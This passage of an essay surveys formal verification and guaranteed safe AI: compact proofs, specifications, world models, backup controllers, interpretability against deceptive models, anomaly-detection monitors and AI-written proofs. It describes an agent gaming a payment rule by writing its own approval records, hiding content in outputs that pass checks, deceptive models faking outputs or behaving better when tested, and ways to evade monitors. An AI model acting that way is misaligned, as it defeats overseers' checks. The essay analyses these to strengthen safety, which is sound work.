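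A high success rate on random sequences doesn't guarantee that a model works on real text. With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens, and almost all of them are gibberish. A model could fail on every sentence that anyone will ever write and still have a success rate that rounds to 100%. To rule this out, the theorem would have to allow no exceptions.

A theorem without exceptions can establish a lot, even if the property it proves seems minor. Gross's example is a web browser that never prints a document unless the user clicks "print". Proving this also proves that attackers can't run whatever code they like in the browser, because such code could print a document. A proof that unwanted printing is rare would not rule out such attacks.

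Filan became more pessimistic when he saw how much Gross's plan requires of a compact proof, and Gross agreed that he should be. Gross doesn't expect such proofs for deployed models as they are, but he sees no fundamental obstacle if developers are willing to change the models at considerable cost.

ARC also needs a specification, which is a mathematical function that scores a model's outputs or their effects on the world. *A Mike's-Eye View* calls this the most neglected part of ARC's agenda. One difficulty is rewarding a model for making the world better without also rewarding it for persuading the user that the world is better.

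Using AI to write the specification is also risky. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, translations from plain language into formal specifications are usually syntactically valid but often have the wrong meaning. For instance, a translation might turn "never make a payment without approval" into "every payment has an approval record". An AI agent could satisfy this rule by writing the approval record itself, so a proof that it always satisfies the rule would give false assurance.

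### Proving things about outputs instead

In May 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed *guaranteed safe AI*, a family of approaches that can avoid proofs about a network's weights. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a design with three parts. A world model predicts the effects of an AI system's output. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks whether the predicted effects meet the specification. The AI system doesn't act on the world directly, so nobody needs to explain how it produced the output.

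Gross also thinks it makes much more sense to prove things about outputs. If a critical system needs a guarantee, he would rather have a general AI model write a small program for it than put the model itself in the system.

This approach avoids the gap between a network and its explanation, but introduces a similar gap between the world model and the world. Hatfield-Dodds makes this objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. The world model has to be accurate enough, and arguing that it is may be no easier than arguing directly that the system is safe.

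Dickson's example is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that the onboard software would run as designed. But one analysis that Dickson cites attributes only about 20% of the risk in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of it.

Ammann replies that a world model can be inexact without being wrong. A model that specifies only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the exact temperature. Such a model is a *sound overapproximation*, which means it includes every outcome that could really happen, and perhaps others. It plays the same role as a valid bound on a network's remainder and, like that bound, is useless if it allows so much that no output passes the check.

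The harder problem is to show that a model of a physical system allows for everything. One of Ammann's examples is a table-tennis robot trained in a simulation that used three extra springs to model the soft rubber of the bat. The simulation was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people, but Ammann acknowledges that it has no certified error bound.

The dispute over DNA synthesis shows how much a safety guarantee depends on its specification. Dalrymple and colleagues suggested using proofs to keep DNA synthesis machines from making dangerous sequences. Dickson argues that predicting how a new virus will affect people would require simulating an entire human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

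Ammann answers that nobody needs to predict the course of a disease. It would be enough to compare each protein that the virus's genes encode with each protein on the surface of human cells, and show that none of the pairs lets the virus in. This would be far easier, though still beyond current abilities, and it would also reject some useful gene therapies. But it would show only that the virus can't enter a cell in this way, which is weaker than showing that it's harmless. Dickson also mentions sequences inserted directly into a cell's DNA, which the check wouldn't cover.

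### Backup controllers and hidden messages

Some versions of guaranteed safe AI need to predict only a short way ahead. In one design, an advanced controller runs a system such as a power grid while a simpler controller stands by. At each step, the verifier checks that the simpler controller could still bring the system back to safety over the next two steps. If recovery would soon be impossible, the simpler controller takes over. This way, the verifier doesn't have to prove that the advanced controller is safe in general. But the design works only if a safe fallback exists, and there is none once a model has given someone dangerous instructions, because it can't take them back.

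An AI system might also hide something harmful in an output that passes the check. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the output is the only one that meets the specification. The system can then either give that output or withhold it, which leaves it one bit of influence. Most tasks have many acceptable outputs, so a weaker requirement would limit how much choice the system has among them.

Ammann concedes that guaranteed safe AI is not promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. The approach suits problems that scientists already understand well, such as managing power grids and supply chains. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that this is enough, because ordinary software won't match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. People will therefore still use the more general systems, which will need some other form of safety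 work.

*Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems* (2026), the abstract of a keynote at the programming-languages conference PLDI, is more optimistic. It describes methods that certify properties such as secure code generation and the risk of catastrophic conversations, with stronger guarantees than ordinary testing. A certificate of conversation risk still depends on the definition of a catastrophic conversation and on which conversations it covers.

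### Running the explanation instead of the network

If the remainder prevents a guarantee, one option is to leave it out and use the idealised model. Gross proposes something like this for systems that are too messy to verify. Developers would simplify the network, work out the principles it uses, and have an AI system write a new program that follows those principles and is easier to verify.

Replacing a network's weights with idealised ones has worked in small cases, lowering the loss in all 55 group multiplication networks that fit the explanation. Language models are not yet explained well enough for this. The best replacement model for Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer network predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, and its features are not a stated algorithm that someone could verify.

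A reader made a similar suggestion in the comments on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a 2025 post by Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. The reader argued that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and so remove any deception in the other 0.1%. Nanda disagreed, at least under the current meaning of "understand", but said a stricter definition might change this. A reconstruction can carry information in the exact strengths of its features, and a feature's label may not describe it exactly. Even if every piece makes sense separately, the combination may do something unexpected.

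### Interpretability as partial evidence

Many researchers who study the inside of models don't expect a guarantee. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is more hopeful in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). Developers now find ways around a model's safeguards only one at a time. He argues that if they could see inside the model, they might be able to block all of them systematically.

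One argument for examining a model's internals is that a deceptive model can produce whatever outputs its testers want to see, but faking its internal processes seems much harder. Nanda, who once accepted this argument, now objects in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that it holds outputs to a stricter standard than internal evidence. Interpretability tools also make errors, and they can't easily prove that a deceptive mechanism is absent, because researchers who find nothing may have missed it.

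Nanda therefore recommends combining several imperfect methods, such as reading a model's written reasoning, setting traps for it, and examining its internal activity. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, describes the aim as detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and using other methods to cover what is missed.

Suppose this means that the internal check catches 81% of dangerous plans and misses 19%, while a second method misses 20%. If the misses are independent, both methods miss 0.19 × 0.20, or 3.8%, of dangerous plans. If they tend to miss the same plans, both could miss as many as 19%. How much a second method helps therefore depends on whether the two fail for different reasons. Assuming independence is risky, because unusual inputs can defeat several methods at once and a capable deceptive model would try to evade all of them.

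Nanda doesn't expect either internal or external methods to be highly reliable against AI systems much smarter than people, unless there is a breakthrough. "Highly reliable" here means something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. Nanda is less sure about what large numbers of AI researchers might achieve.

Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness shows how a laboratory can use partial evidence. A model that recognises a test may behave better during the test than it would in real use. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) discusses how Anthropic studied this in a Claude Sonnet model using *steering*, which means adding a chosen direction to a model's internal activity. This simple method worked better than more complex ones.

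Steering of this kind can make a behavioural test more informative without explaining the whole model. If a model behaves worse when researchers suppress its awareness of being tested, they have learned something important. If its behaviour stays the same, that is weaker evidence of safety, because the steering direction may not capture all of that awareness. Nanda's team has moved away from trying to understand models completely, towards work that it can test on today's models and connect to specific safety goals.

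### Using the remainder as an alarm

An explanation that fails on some inputs might still help if we can tell when it fails. Suppose a max-of-four network answers 40 on a list whose largest number is 40, but gives most of its attention to a 12. The answer is right, but the network didn't reach it the way the explanation describes. A monitor could flag this by comparing the network with the idealised model on that one list, without needing a bound that covers all other lists.

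ARC calls its version of this idea *mechanistic anomaly detection*. If we know why a model usually does well, we might be able to detect when it seems to do well for a different reason. This could reveal a model that only pretends to cooperate, or one that gets a high score without doing its task. But according to *A Mike's-Eye View*, nobody has turned the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture, let alone provided serious evidence for it. ARC has mostly set it aside for now.

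Less ambitious alarms don't need a full theory. One reader of Nanda's post suggested flagging a model that uses complex bioengineering concepts while writing a cake recipe. The unusually strong feature interactions on the story-writing model's trigger word are encouraging, but this evidence comes from one planted trigger in a small model.

False alarms are likely to be a major problem, because the remainder also tends to be large on unusual but harmless inputs. Suppose a monitor flags 1% of a billion uses, including 900 of the 1,000 dangerous ones. It raises 10 million alarms, and only about one in 11,000 is real. A second, more resource-intensive check could sort through them, but the monitor would still miss 100 dangerous uses. An attacker who knows how the monitor works could also look for harmful inputs that the explanation seems to fit.

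### What AI-written proofs change

A *proof assistant* such as Lean checks every step of a proof, so an AI system can write the proof without anyone having to trust the system. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) points out that proof checking is also harder to cheat than ordinary software tests. A proof has to cover every case, whereas a program can pass a set of tests and still fail on all other inputs.

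ARIA, a British government research agency, runs a programme based on guaranteed safe AI. It set aside £18 million to develop specialised AI systems for the programme, but moved the money to proof tools because it expected general AI models to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. It now focuses more on verified software, and its leading idea in late 2025 was a firewall to protect critical infrastructure.

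AI makes very long proofs more practical. Gross told Filan that a proof about a program usually takes 10 to 100 times as many lines as the program. For Linux, with about 30 million lines, that means 300 million to 3 billion lines of proof. People couldn't write this much at a reasonable cost, but AI systems might. Checking could then become the bottleneck, because checking time can grow faster than program length.

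The length of a compact proof about a network doesn't include the computation used to find it. Better AI could find shorter proofs than people have found, including for the max-of-four networks, since nobody has shown that the existing proofs are the shortest possible. But if a given network has no short proof that its errors stay small, even a more capable AI can't find one. AI could instead help train a different network that has a shorter proof, as Gross suggests.

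Dickson expects AI to help with proofs but doubts that it will solve the modelling and specification problems before advanced AI becomes dangerous. Ammann thinks AI assistants can help much sooner, for example by finding surprising cases that a draft specification allows. People would still review the specification, because a mistake or deliberate loophole in it could undermine every proof that relies on it.

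By May 2026, Ammann expected more trust to rest on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the search for proofs (*Safeguarded AI*). In the payment example, the proof checker would accept a correct proof that every payment has an approval record, even if the AI agent had written all the records itself. A more capable AI system would be better at both proving theorems and finding such loopholes, so people would have to check the definition of "approval" more carefully.
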